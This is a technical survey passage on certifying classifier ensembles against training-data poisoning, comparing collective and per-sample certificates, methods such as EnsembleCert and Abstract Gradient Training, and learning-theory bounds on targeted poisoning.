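The per-sample figures agree to within a percentage point, and Wang and colleagues measured 46.44% at a budget of 10. The ensembles are therefore about equally robust when each prediction is attacked separately, and the budgets are in the same units. Most of the difference must come from the collective step.

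Batch size probably explains little of the difference between Ooi's results and those of Chen and colleagues. At a budget of 10, Ooi's figure does rise with batch size, from 46.30% with batches of one to 50.50% with batches of 100 and 54.34% with batches of 400. The best batch size for Chen and colleagues was 75, but they batch only the predictions that the attacker can change. Ooi appears to batch the whole test set, including images that are already certified and images that the ensemble gets wrong anyway. Only about 24% of the images are both correct and vulnerable, so a batch of 400 contains about 95 of them, which is not many more than 75.

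The smaller batches make this more puzzling. Ooi's batches of 100 have about 24 vulnerable correct predictions each, yet they give a gain of 4.2 points, as much as Chen and colleagues got from batches three times that size. If both solvers had finished and both programs counted the same damage, the larger batches should have given a clearly larger gain.

Solver time could explain it. Ooi chose batch sizes that the solver could finish, or nearly finish, within 30 minutes. Batches of 400 took nine minutes on average, or almost six seconds per vulnerable correct prediction. Chen and colleagues allowed two seconds. Ooi also used a newer version of the same solver, Gurobi. If the solver stopped early on many of Chen and colleagues' batches and left a loose upper limit, their certificate is valid but understates what the ensemble can withstand.

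The counting rule is the other possible explanation for the four-point gap, but its estimated effect is too small. Chen and colleagues' written-out program counts every tie as a win for the attacker. Ignoring the tie rule gives the attacker the equivalent of half a capture on perhaps half of the predictions. Near a budget of 10, each further capture lowers the certified fraction by about 2.5 points, which suggests a loss of around 0.6 points.

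The reported gains could be too large if Ooi's code ignores captured votes for third classes, because such votes are common on CIFAR-10. This error could be larger than the one in the other direction, but the program printed in the thesis is not enough to determine whether the code makes it.

Ooi's gains are not implausibly large. At budgets of 3 and 5, they amount to about 44% of the vulnerable correct predictions, close to the exact 41% that Wang and colleagues found at a budget of one. Running both programs to completion on the same votes would settle whether the gains are correct. Until someone does that, a gain of about four points at a budget of 10 is safer to rely on.

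### What makes the gain large or small

A collective certificate helps when the base models misclassify different test points. With a budget of 5, it saved 25% of the vulnerable correct predictions on Electricity but less than 2% on Bank. Both datasets have two classes and 20 base models, and the solver finished on both, so neither batching nor solver time affects the comparison.

The Bank results also drop suddenly when the budget rises from two to three. Correct predictions with a per-sample certificate fall from 7,403 to 5,755, and the share saved by the collective certificate falls from 10% to 2%. Perhaps many customers in the test set have similar records and get nearly the same votes from the same models, so one attack would change all of their predictions.

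The method itself can also separate test points. With nearest neighbors, an attacker has to divide the budget between distant groups of test points. In the 2020 preprint of *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu, Cao and Gong report an improvement of 15.1% on MNIST with 1,000 poisoned examples.

The gain also depends on the budget relative to the number of base models, and is largest at a middling budget. In Ooi's MNIST experiment with 1,200 base models, the gain was 0.2 points at a budget of 100, 1.4 at 200, 3.6 at 300 and 1.5 at 500. On CIFAR-10, Ooi and Chen et al. both found the largest gains when the attacker could capture around a fifth to a quarter of the models. On Fashion-MNIST, the gain was largest at 40%, probably because vote margins are larger there.

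The saving, as a share of the vulnerable predictions, usually shrinks as the budget grows. Chen and colleagues explain that the number of possible attacks rises so steeply that a single attack is likely to spoil most of the vulnerable predictions. The theoretical ceiling for two classes rises with the budget, from 1/2 at a budget of one to 31/32 at a budget of five, but the saving does not come near it on any of these datasets at the larger budgets.

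Solver effort can change which ensemble looks best. In Ooi's CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 10, Finite Aggregation beats Deep Partition Aggregation per sample, by 48.16% to 46.30%, but loses collectively, by 52.86% to 54.34%. Ooi concludes that the benefit of collective analysis can outweigh that of a stronger voting method. But the reversal probably reflects the difficulty of the search rather than the robustness of the ensembles. Finite Aggregation's overlapping ensemble is much harder to search, so its batches had only 40 images, compared with 400 for Deep Partition Aggregation. With batches of 20, Finite Aggregation reached 51.95%, more than Deep Partition Aggregation reached with batches of 100.

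### Comparing published figures

Certificates can be compared only on the same quantity, and papers often report several side by side. For Bank with a budget of one, Chen and colleagues report a 29.7% reduction in the number of predictions an attacker can change, from 401 to 282. Out of 10,000 predictions, 119 more are certified but only 43 more are certified correct, so certified accuracy rises by 0.43 percentage points, not 29.7.

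A comparison of the two kinds of certificate should also use the same ensemble for both. Ooi's abstract reports up to 14% more certified test samples than per-sample Deep Partition Aggregation. That figure compares 33.90% with 19.46% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 20, but the higher result uses a stronger ensemble, with 16 averaged models per part and a run-off vote. The per-sample certificate for that ensemble gives 27.43%, so about 8 of the 14 points come from the better ensemble and 6.5 from the collective certificate. The comparison of 94% with 37% by Lai and colleagues has the same weakness. In one setting on CIFAR-FS, their classifier scored 98% without any attack and the older method scored 88%.

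Two certificates for the same training method can apply to different classifiers. Chen and colleagues ran Jia and colleagues' probabilistic certificate for random bagging and concluded that it is weaker than both deterministic ones. This is true at the smallest budget, but on Fashion-MNIST, with 50 models and a budget of 5, the probabilistic certificate covers 6,557 correct predictions and the other two cover none. This is possible because the probabilistic certificate applies to the idealized ensemble, not the 50 trained models.

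Budgets must be in the same unit to be compared. One of Ooi's definitions lets the attacker replace $K$ training examples, which could affect $2K$ parts, but the program allows only $K$ poisoned examples in total, so the results should be read as covering $K$ insertions or deletions. Chen and colleagues give budgets as percentages of the number of base models, and 5% of 50 is 2.5. Their per-sample result at that budget (63.05%) is very close to Wang and colleagues' result for a budget of 3 (63.15%). A solver given a limit of 2.5 could capture only two models, so the collective result may be for a weaker attacker than the per-sample result. Columns where the budget is a whole number of models are safer to quote.

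Reports of collective results should also include the batch size and whether the batches contain predictions that cannot change. Without the second detail, Ooi's batch size of 400 and Chen and colleagues' 75 look like very different amounts of work. Reports should also include the solver's time limit and the share of batches it finished.

Finally, the certificate has to use the solver's upper limit on the damage. Ooi states that unfinished batches use this limit. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they report the limit or the worst attack found, but their CIFAR-10 results point to the limit. At a budget of 10, the undivided program allows for 2,148 spoiled predictions and the batched one for 1,883. If the solver had found a real attack that spoiled 2,148, the batched certificate would be false. So 2,148 must be an upper limit, assuming the batched certificate is valid. A paper that printed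 both the upper limit and the worst attack found would save readers from having to infer this, and would show how much a longer search could still improve the certificate.

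## Assuming the attacker controls less than a whole base model

A collective certificate assumes that the attacker chooses one set of changes for all predictions, but it still assumes that changing one example gives the attacker full control of a base model. This overstates the attacker's power over most models. A classifier trained on 5,000 labels, for example, rarely changes its answer because one label is wrong. If the defender can prove that a base model withstands a certain number of changes, the attacker must change more examples than that to control its vote.

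Suppose every base model provably keeps its vote on a test input until the attacker changes at least $t$ examples in its part. If the half-margin rule certifies a budget of $r^*$, the attacker must control at least $r^*+1$ votes, which requires changing at least $t(r^*+1)$ examples. The certified budget therefore rises to $t(r^*+1)-1$. For the 30–12–8 vote, $t=5$ would raise the certified budget from 9 to 49.

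### Looking for the cheapest votes

In practice, some base models are much easier to change than others, and the attacker will look for the easiest. EnsembleCert, a method from Mohgaonkar and colleagues, finds the successful attack on a single prediction that uses the fewest label flips. For each base model and each class, it needs as input the smallest number of flips in that model's part of the training data that makes the model vote for that class.

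Suppose five base models vote on a photograph, and ties go to the class that comes first alphabetically:

| Base model | Vote now | Flips to make it vote "dog" | Flips to make it vote "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 7 | 2 |
| B | cat | 4 | 6 |
| C | cat | 9 | 8 |
| D | dog | 0 | 5 |
| E | fox | 5 | 0 |

Cat has three votes, and dog and fox have one each, so the half-margin rule certifies a budget of one flip. If we account for how many flips it takes to change each model's vote, the smallest successful attack needs six. Four flips turn B to "dog" and two turn A to "fox". Cat then has one vote and the others have two each, and dog wins the tie. The certified budget is therefore five. Turning A to "fox" helps dog because it takes a vote away from cat, and it needs five fewer flips than turning A to "dog".

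For each rival, EnsembleCert looks only for the fewest flips that put that rival ahead of the current winner, even if another class then beats both. For example, the same six flips put fox ahead of cat, although dog wins. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that the smallest of these numbers over all rivals is still correct, because the class that does win is also one of the rivals.

This simplification makes the search fast because the attacker has at most three sensible options for each base model: leave it alone, switch its vote to the rival, or switch its vote to whichever other class takes the least effort. Each option removes zero, one or two votes from the winner's lead. Finding the combination that removes enough votes with the least total effort is a form of the knapsack problem. For each rival, dynamic programming solves it in time proportional to the square of the number of base models.

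### Prices for label flips

The hard part is finding how many changes to the training data an attacker needs to change each base model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do this for attackers who can only flip labels, using the semi-supervised version of Deep Partition Aggregation. In this version, a network is first trained on all the images without their labels, for instance by predicting how far an image has been rotated. The network then turns each image into a list of features. Each base model is a classifier trained on the features and labels in its own part of the data, so flipping a label can affect only the classifier trained on that part.

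To find how many flips each classifier withstands, Mohgaonkar and colleagues developed ScaLabelCert. It relies on a known result about very wide neural networks. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly training on one input affects the output for another:

$$Q(x, x') = \mathbb{E}\left[\langle \nabla_\theta f(x), \nabla_\theta f(x') \rangle\right],$$

where $f$ is the network, $\theta$ its parameters, and the average is over random starting parameters. As the network's width goes to infinity, training it with a soft-margin loss becomes equivalent to training a support vector machine, a simpler classifier, with this kernel. With two classes, labeled $+1$ and $-1$, the sign of the following score gives the prediction for a test input $x$:

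$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, Q(x_i, x),$$

where $y_i$ is the label of training example $x_i$ and training sets each weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and a constant $C$.

Normally the weights depend on the labels, so flipping one label can change all of them. An earlier method, LabelCert, searched over labels and weights together and could handle only a few hundred training examples. ScaLabelCert avoids this search by choosing a small enough $C$. Training minimizes

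$$-\sum_i \alpha_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\alpha_j\, y_i y_j\, Q(x_i,x_j),$$

and the slope of this expression in $\alpha_i$ is at most $C\sum_j |Q(x_i,x_j)| - 1$. If $C$ is so small that this is never positive, raising a weight never makes the result worse. Every weight can then go to its maximum $C$, whatever the labels are.

Each label now adds a fixed amount to the score, and flipping the label reverses the sign of that amount. Suppose six training labels contribute 4, 3, 3, 2, −1 and −2 in favor of the predicted class, for a total of 9. Flipping the label worth 4 lowers the total to 1, and also flipping one worth 3 lowers it to −5, so the attacker needs two flips. Flipping the largest contributions first takes the fewest flips, so the defender can find that number just by sorting the contributions.

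The same approach works for wide networks trained with a squared-error loss, because they correspond to kernel regression, whose score is also a fixed weighted sum of the labels. With more than two classes, ScaLabelCert is still exact for a single model, but it is NP-hard to find the fewest labels an attacker must change to make a model vote for one particular class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore compute a lower and an upper limit on each of these numbers. The lower limits give a valid certificate for the ensemble, and using the upper limits instead gave almost the same result in their experiments.

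### Ten parts instead of a thousand

For correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 label flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. The median was about a quarter larger with a hundredth of the base models. With ten base models, the half-margin rule could never certify more than five flips. On MNIST, EnsembleCert's median was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200.

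These results come from kernel regression with strong regularization, a penalty that keeps any one label from having much influence. With weak regularization, a few flips could change a base model, and more parts gave larger certificates, as they do under the half-margin rule. For support vector machines on CIFAR-10, the number of parts made little difference until the parts became so small that a single flip could change a base model. From that point, EnsembleCert and the half-margin rule gave the same result.

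The comparison between 10 and 1,000 parts uses the same kind of base model for both. Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised ensemble, with different base models and 1,000 parts, had a median certificate of 392 flips on CIFAR-10, compared with EnsembleCert's 219. It did so under the ordinary half-margin rule, and its median is over all test images, which is a stricter standard. EnsembleCert therefore shows that a defender can get large certificates from few base models, but not that few base models are always best.

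Mohgaonkar and colleagues also question whether to split the data at all. A single support vector machine trained on all of CIFAR-10 still had some certified correct predictions at 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels. With 1,000 parts, the half-margin rule cannot certify a prediction against more than 500 flips. In a test on the digits 1 and 7, a single regression model's certified fraction was still nearly 80% at the budget where the best ensemble's fell to zero.

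The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units, the difference from the kernel classifier shrinks roughly as $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, so a certificate for a real network is approximate. A defender who needs a strict guarantee could deploy the kernel classifier itself. The CIFAR-10 network has one hidden layer and no nonlinear step, so it computes only a linear function of the features.

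EnsembleCert also takes longer than counting votes. For support vector machines on CIFAR-10, certifying one image took about 5 seconds with 50 parts and just under 2 minutes with 500. At those rates, certifying 10,000 test images would take about 14 hours with 50 parts and almost two weeks with 500.

### Enclosing every model the attacker could produce

Attackers who can also alter or replace images affect the features as well as the labels, so they need a different treatment. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper limits for every model parameter that together enclose every model the attacker could produce. A prediction is certified if all parameter values within these limits give the same result.

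Training starts from known parameters, so the two limits are equal at first. At each step, the method computes how much the model's outputs could vary within the current limits, then how much each example's gradient could vary, and then how far the attacker could push the average gradient. It updates the parameter limits accordingly.

An arbitrary new example could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so the defender clips every entry of every gradient to lie between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. If the attacker can replace $n$ of the $b$ examples in a batch, the upper limit on the average gradient for one parameter is

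$$\frac{1}{b}\left(\text{sum of the } b-n \text{ largest upper limits} + n\kappa\right).$$

The method repeats this calculation separately for each parameter, which makes the limits loose. Replacing one example might push the first parameter furthest, while replacing another might do the same for the second. The limits allow both parameters to move that far at once, even if the attacker can replace only one example. The maximum is inside the sum, as it is in $L_{\text{each}}$, except that the attacker chooses anew for each parameter instead of each prediction.

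Two other simplifications make the limits looser. The method treats an attacker with $n$ examples for the whole dataset as having $n$ in every batch. Each training step also starts from the full range left by the previous one, so the limits keep widening. The method therefore works best with large batches, small models and short training, and it gives weaker results with many classes.

The guarantee also assumes that the starting parameters, the training settings and the order of the examples stay fixed. Replacing an example leaves the others in their batches, but inserting one can push later examples into different batches. These limits do not cover that change, which matters for an ensemble that has to withstand insertions.

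Mohgaonkar and colleagues used an earlier version of these limits in EnsembleCert, for linear base models of finite width, to bound the number of flips needed to change each base model's vote. They raised the number of flips until the proof failed, and used the result as the bound for every class. This gave larger certificates on CIFAR-10 than the half-margin rule, but the method was so slow that they tried only small numbers of parts. For a single classifier on the same features, ScaLabelCert certified considerably more than the parameter limits did.

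### Finding the worst attack exactly

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, February 2026) removed this looseness by writing the entire training run as one optimization problem. The unknowns include the attacker's changes, the parameters after every training step and the predictions on the test set. A solver looks for the changes that do the most damage. If it finishes, it returns the worst possible attack and an exact certificate. If it stops early, its upper limit on the damage is still a valid certificate.

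The solver can handle only tiny problems. All the experiments used a single linear layer, with 80 training examples for Iris (a dataset of flower measurements), 100 for a synthetic dataset called half-moons and 320 for a diabetes dataset. On half-moons, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack for up to five label flips, but not for six or more. Looser methods did worse on such small datasets, and their certified test accuracy was 0% in every setting.

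The base models of a large ensemble may have even fewer training examples. With 1,200 parts, each MNIST base model trains on about 50 digits. But those models are neural networks that take 784 pixels as input, while the models in these experiments take at most ten features.

### Tolerance and voting on half-moons

Ooi combined Abstract Gradient Training with voting on the half-moons data, two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. Ooi measured the share of the test area where the prediction provably could not change, whether or not it was correct. With only two classes, the possible error with votes for third classes does not arise.

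Proving a tolerance for each base model helped a great deal at a small budget. With 20 base models and a budget of 5, the collective certificate covered 85.1% of the area when the attacker was assumed to fully control each base model it affected, 92.9% with Finite Aggregation, and 99.0% when each base model had a proven tolerance.

Ooi also tested five base models with a budget of 20, at which nothing would be certified if the attacker could fully control base models. When each model was trained on 10,000 points, tolerance and per-sample certification covered 78.6% of the area, and a collective certificate covered 87.9%. A single model trained on 10,000 points covered 74.3%.

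The comparison with the single model is unfair, however, because the ensemble had five times as much data. When Ooi divided a fixed set of 50,000 points, the single model did better, with 93.4% compared with 87.4% for five base models and 82.1% for ten. Smaller parts make the parameter limits looser, which lowers each base model's proven tolerance. In a similar experiment, the ensemble overtook the single model only at around 65 base models, when each one could withstand about one poisoned point and most of the protection came from voting.

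Ooi's proposal to mix tolerant and ordinary base models is harder to assess. The thesis reports that an ensemble of 20 ordinary base models, with no proven tolerance, certified 81.3% of the area at a budget of 20. This cannot be right, because an attacker with 20 examples could poison all 20 parts and change every prediction. The figure is probably for a smaller budget, so it does not show how much certified area the mixture gains or loses.

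Finding the tolerances is also slow. Each budget the defender tests requires a separate training run, which takes about four times as long as normal. Testing budgets of 5, 10, 15 and 20 therefore takes about 16 times as long as training the ensemble once in the normal way.

### Attackers who control features

Splitting up the examples does not help if the attacker controls part of every example. *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2024) gives the example of a sensor network in which each feature comes from a different sensor. An attacker who takes over one sensor can alter its feature in every training example and every test input, and so affect every base model in an ordinary partitioned ensemble.

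Their method, feature partition aggregation, instead splits the features among the base models, each of which trains on all the examples. A corrupted feature then affects at most one vote, so the prediction is guaranteed as long as the attacker controls no more features than half the vote margin. A feature that the attacker alters both in training and at test time counts only once. The certificate therefore covers any combination of poisoning, test-time attacks and backdoor triggers that stays within this limit.

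The method keeps the full-control assumption, because one corrupted feature can change a base model's vote in any way. Unlike methods that split the examples, it trains every base model on every example, so a single inserted example can affect all the votes. The main version of the certificate also assumes that the attacker does not change the training labels.

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared feature partitioning with randomized ablation, a defense that hides random sets of features and covers only test-time attacks. Feature partitioning raised the median certificate from 10 pixels to 13 on CIFAR-10, from 10 to 12 on MNIST, and from one feature to four on a weather dataset. It also made certification up to 3,000 times faster, because it generally needs fewer than 200 evaluations for one prediction, while randomized ablation can require 100,000. Run-off voting can also be used with feature partitioning,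 and in one small example with four base models it raised the certificate from zero features to one.

### Combining tolerance with the attacker's choice

A defender can drop the full-control assumption, the assumption that the attacker chooses anew for each prediction, or both:

| | Attacker chooses anew for each prediction | Attacker chooses once |
|---|---|---|
| One example captures a base model | Half the vote margin | Chen and colleagues' integer program |
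| Each base model has a proven tolerance | EnsembleCert | Integer program with a price for each vote |

The combination is simple if changing any base model's vote takes the same number of examples, $t$, on every test point. An attacker with a budget of $r$ examples can then capture at most $r/t$ base models, rounded down, and the defender can run the ordinary collective program with that number. In the earlier example, each of three base models misclassifies a different one of three photographs. Suppose changing each vote takes two examples. An attacker with a budget of two or three can capture only one base model, so at least one prediction stays the same. With a budget of four, the attacker can capture two models and change all three predictions.

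When the number of changed examples needed to alter a vote varies, the collective program must track how many examples the attacker changes in each part. Let $a_j$ be the number changed in part $j$, and let $\rho_{ij}^c$ be the number needed to make base model $j$ vote for class $c$ on test point $x_i$. The program allows that vote only if $a_j \ge \rho_{ij}^c$, and the sum of the $a_j$ must stay within the budget. A collective certificate can gain more here than under full control, because changing a base model's vote may take more changed examples on some test points than on others.

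This program is sound but not tight. Suppose five label flips can change a base model's vote on photo 1, and five other flips can change its vote on photo 2. The program counts only the number of flips, so it lets the attacker change both votes with five. With ScaLabelCert's support vector machines, the defender knows how much each label contributes on each test point, so the program could choose which labels to flip and avoid this error. For CIFAR-10, it would then make 50,000 choices instead of one for each part. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report only per-sample certificates.

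For feature attacks, the right certificate depends on whether the attacker controls the same features for every prediction. An attacker who has taken over three sensors is limited to those three, so a collective certificate applies. Even though the poisoned training data stays the same, an attacker who can alter different pixels in each test image chooses anew for each prediction, so only per-sample certificates are safe.

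## From a fixed test set to the population it was drawn from

A collective certificate for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images guarantees a minimum accuracy on those images under any one attack within the budget. If the images are a random sample of what the ensemble's users submit, that minimum also applies to new images, after a small deduction for sampling error.

### The deduction for sampling error

Suppose the attacker can capture $r$ of $k$ base models. For any set $A$ of $r$ base models, let $e_A(x,y)$ be 1 if an attacker who controls those models can make the prediction on $x$ differ from the correct label $y$, and 0 otherwise. Let $p_A$ be the average of $e_A$ over the population and $\hat p_A$ its average over the $N$ test points. The certified accuracy on the test set is $1-\max_A \hat p_A$. The defender wants a lower bound on $1-\max_A p_A$, the accuracy on new points under the worst attack.

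For one fixed set $A$, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the test set makes the attack look much weaker than it is:

$$\Pr\left[\,p_A - \hat p_A \ge \varepsilon\,\right] \le e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The defender does not know which set the attacker will choose. The obvious remedy is a union bound, which adds up the chances of failure over all $\binom{k}{r}$ sets. To keep the total below $\delta$, the defender needs

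$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\binom{k}{r} + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With 50 base models and 10 captures, the attacker can choose among about 10.3 billion sets of models, and the natural logarithm of that number is 23.1. For 10,000 test points and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 3.6 percentage points. Whether a point is correct and holds a per-sample certificate does not depend on the attacker's choice, so the term for the number of sets drops out for the certified fraction, which loses only 1.2 percentage points.

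On these figures, much of the benefit of collective analysis would disappear. The 4.1-point gain that Chen and colleagues measured in this setting would shrink to 1.7 points. With 20 captures, the union bound subtracts 4.2 points, which would make the collective certificate slightly worse than the per-sample count. With 1,200 base models and 300 captures, the loss would be 18 points, compared with a gain of 3.6 points in Ooi's MNIST experiment.

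Fortunately, the defender does not need the union bound here. One set of base models, $A^*$, does the most damage in the population. The defender cannot identify it, but it is the same set whichever test points come up, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it alone. With 95% confidence,

$$\max_A p_A = p_{A^*} \le \hat p_{A^*} + 0.012 \le \max_A \hat p_A + 0.012.$$

The last step holds because the collective program searches every set, including $A^*$. The collective certificate therefore loses the same 1.2 points as the certified fraction, regardless of the number of base models, and keeps its full advantage. For the CIFAR-10 ensemble with a budget of 10, it guarantees 49.9% accuracy on new images, compared with 45.8% from the per-sample count. The argument still holds if the defender splits the test set into batches or stops the solver early, since both can only overstate the damage.

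The union bound does show how pessimistic the test-set result might be. The worst attack on a test set exploits chance features of that sample, so on average it does more damage there than any attack does in the population. With 95% confidence, the excess is at most 3.6 points in this example.

### Conditions for using it

The calculation assumes that the ensemble was fixed before the test points were drawn. A defender who trains ten ensembles and publishes the best result has let the test set influence the choice, and must allow for ten chances of error. That raises the deduction from 1.2 points to 1.6. For a single ensemble, publishing guarantees for 20 budgets that must all hold at once raises it from 1.2 points to 1.7. Researchers have compared designs on the CIFAR-10 test set for years, so no such deduction is strictly exact for that set.

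The test points must also be correctly labeled and drawn independently from the population the ensemble will serve. Ten thousand frames from a few videos contain much less information than ten thousand separate photographs. If the population changes after testing, the guarantee no longer applies.

The guarantee also depends on what the attacker knows. It covers accuracy over the whole population, but an attacker may know exactly which inputs are coming next and choose which models to capture accordingly. For a batch of $M$ known inputs, the defender can use the union bound to add a second deduction, with $M$ in place of $N$ in the formula. With 50 base models and 10 captures, this deduction is 3.6 points for a batch of 10,000, 11 points for 1,000 and 36 points for 100. For a single input the bound is useless, and only a per-sample certificate helps.

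### When the attacker must lower overall accuracy

The deduction applies to an ensemble that already exists. Learning theory covers the best guarantee any learner could achieve against each kind of attacker, and these guarantees differ much more than the gains measured on particular ensembles suggest.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who adds poisoned examples once and wants to raise the average loss on new data. The defender removes outliers, then trains a linear classifier on what remains. Suppose the poisoned examples amount to a fraction $\eta$ of the clean ones, and let $F$ be the set of examples that the outlier filter accepts. For any classifier $\theta$, the worst average training loss is at most

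$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell(\theta; x, y) \;+\; \eta \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

Training finds the classifier with the lowest total loss, so its total cannot exceed this value for any $\theta$ the defender tries. The attacker's contribution is the poisoned fraction times the highest loss on any example that passes the filter. The loss is at least 1 on every mistake, so a bound on the loss also bounds the error rate.

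Steinhardt and colleagues used a filter based on the true center of each class and obtained upper limits on the error with 30% poisoned data: 7% for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart and 10% for telling dog photographs from fish photographs. For IMDB film reviews, an attack with only 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, because the reviews have many irrelevant features, which leave room for harmful examples that pass the filter. A real defender has to estimate the class centers from the poisoned data. With 30% poison, the attacker could then corrupt the filter too and raise the error on the digits to 40%.

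These limits are approximate because they assume that training loss is close to test loss and that filtering removes little of importance from the clean data. The first assumption also generalizes from a sample to a population, and it needs a regularized model because the same data is used to train the classifier and measure its loss.

An older line of theory also considers attackers who do not know the test point. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) traces it to Valiant's 1985 work on malicious noise. To see how the error depends on the corrupted fraction, suppose one of the rules the learner can choose is always right, and the attacker replaces a fraction $\eta$ of the training examples. The right rule disagrees with at most $\eta$ of the poisoned data, so if the learner picks the rule with the fewest disagreements, that rule also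 disagrees with at most $\eta$. The chosen rule could also be wrong on the fraction $\eta$ of the original data that the attacker replaced, so its error on the clean training set is at most $2\eta$.

With enough data, every rule's error on the sample is close to its error in the population. The learner's error on new points is then at most $2\eta$ plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. Only that term depends on the complexity of the repertoire. Except in trivial cases, no learner can get its error much below $\eta$, because the attacker can relabel every example in a region that holds just under a fraction $\eta$ of the data.

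### When the attacker knows the test point

An attacker who targets a single prediction can choose where the learner's mistakes fall. After any one attack, the learner may be wrong on only a $2\eta$ fraction of the population, but a different attack can cause mistakes on different points. The fraction of points that at least one attack can make the learner get wrong may therefore be much larger than $2\eta$, and it depends on how many places the learner's rules can change independently.

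The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of rules is. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labeling those points with 0 and 1, some rule in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the class of rules that assign 1 to every number above some cutoff and 0 to every other number has VC dimension 1. These rules can give a single number either label, but they cannot label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. The class of rules that divide a plane in two with a straight line has VC dimension 3.

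Hanneke and colleagues proved that if some rule in the class is always right, the lowest error anyone can guarantee against such an attacker is proportional to $d\eta$. Their proof that no learner can do better uses $d$ shattered points, all but one of them rare. Take $d = 101$ and $\eta = 0.1\%$, with 100,000 training examples. One point makes up 95% of the population, and each of the other 100 makes up 0.05%. Each rare point appears about 50 times in the training set, and the attacker can replace 100 examples, so the attacker can relabel every copy of whichever rare point is the target. The learner can then only guess the target's label, because the labels of the other points give no information about it.

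This puts all 100 rare points, or 5% of the population, at risk. An attacker who had to choose once could relabel only about two of them, or 0.1% of the population. The 50-fold difference comes entirely from letting the attacker choose anew for each prediction, as in the inequality between the two counts.

### Where voting enters the proofs

The matching guarantee comes from partitioning and voting. Hanneke and colleagues cut $n$ training examples into about $7\eta n$ parts, so each part has at least $1/(7\eta)$ examples. The proof has three steps:

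1. The attacker can replace $\eta n$ examples, which affect at most one sixth of the parts after rounding.
2. A known learning method, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, has an expected error of at most $d/(s+1)$ after training on $s$ clean examples. Each base model's expected error is therefore at most $7\eta d$.
3. By Markov's inequality, one sixth or more of the base models are wrong on at most $6 \times 7\eta d = 42\eta d$ of new points. On all other points, fewer than one sixth are wrong before the attack and at most one sixth more afterwards, so the majority is still right.

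They split the data in its original order, which is safe because their attacker replaces examples in place and cannot insert any. The vote also gives per-sample certificates for about $\eta n$ replacements on most test points. However, the upper limit of $42\eta d$ is more than 1,300 times the lower limit of $\eta d/32$ (for small $\eta d$), so these results describe how the error grows but don't predict its size for a real ensemble.

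Gao and colleagues had used the same technique a year earlier for attackers whose budget $b$ grows more slowly than the number of training examples $m$. They split the training set into $\sqrt{bm}$ parts of $\sqrt{m/b}$ examples each. With a million examples and a budget of 100, that gives 10,000 parts of 100 examples, and the attacker can affect at most 1% of the parts. As $m$ grows relative to $b$, each base model gets more data and the attacker can affect a smaller share of the parts, so the error under attack goes to zero. The full proof also covers attackers who can reorder the data, by assigning examples to parts with a hash function and using four times as many parts.

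If the attacker cannot see the learner's random choices, voting is unnecessary. Gao and colleagues show that the learner can instead train one model on a random subsample of $\sqrt{m/b}$ examples. In the example above, this subsample of 100 would include a poisoned example at most 1% of the time. However, the method provides no certificates.

They also proved that if the attacker can change any fixed fraction of the data, however small, the error can approach 100%. The proof places points on two parallel circles in three-dimensional space, with one label for each circle. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the target and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane then separates the altered labels perfectly, and a good learner will find it. This seems to contradict the later result by Hanneke and colleagues. The separating planes have a VC dimension of 3, so Hanneke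 and colleagues guarantee an error of at most 12.6% when 0.1% of the data is corrupted.

Both results are correct because they concern different learners. Gao and colleagues' result applies to learners whose error without an attack goes to zero as the data grows, so they eventually fit details as small as the altered arc. When $\eta$ is 0.1%, Hanneke and colleagues' learner trains each base model on about 143 examples, however many are available, and uses any extra data to train more base models. It gives up some accuracy when there is no attack so that the attacker cannot fool most of the models with a change that small.

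### When no rule is always right

Real data usually contains noise, so even the best rule in the class makes some mistakes. Theorists call this the agnostic case, and write OPT for the best rule's error. A voting learner can keep the error under attack below a constant times OPT plus a term proportional to $d\eta$. But Hanneke and colleagues also proved that an attacker can raise any deterministic learner's error to about 2·OPT.

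To see why, suppose the learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and has to predict another one. OPT is 50%, and the natural deterministic prediction is whichever side came up more often. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who knows the next toss can nearly always change the majority by altering about 1% of the data. The learner is then wrong almost every time.

A random choice prevents this. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that the smallest excess over OPT a randomized learner can achieve is about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors. For the coin, the learner takes the majority of a random subsample of about $1/\eta$ tosses. On average, about one of these is corrupted, but changing the majority usually takes about $\sqrt{1/\eta}$ corrupted tosses.

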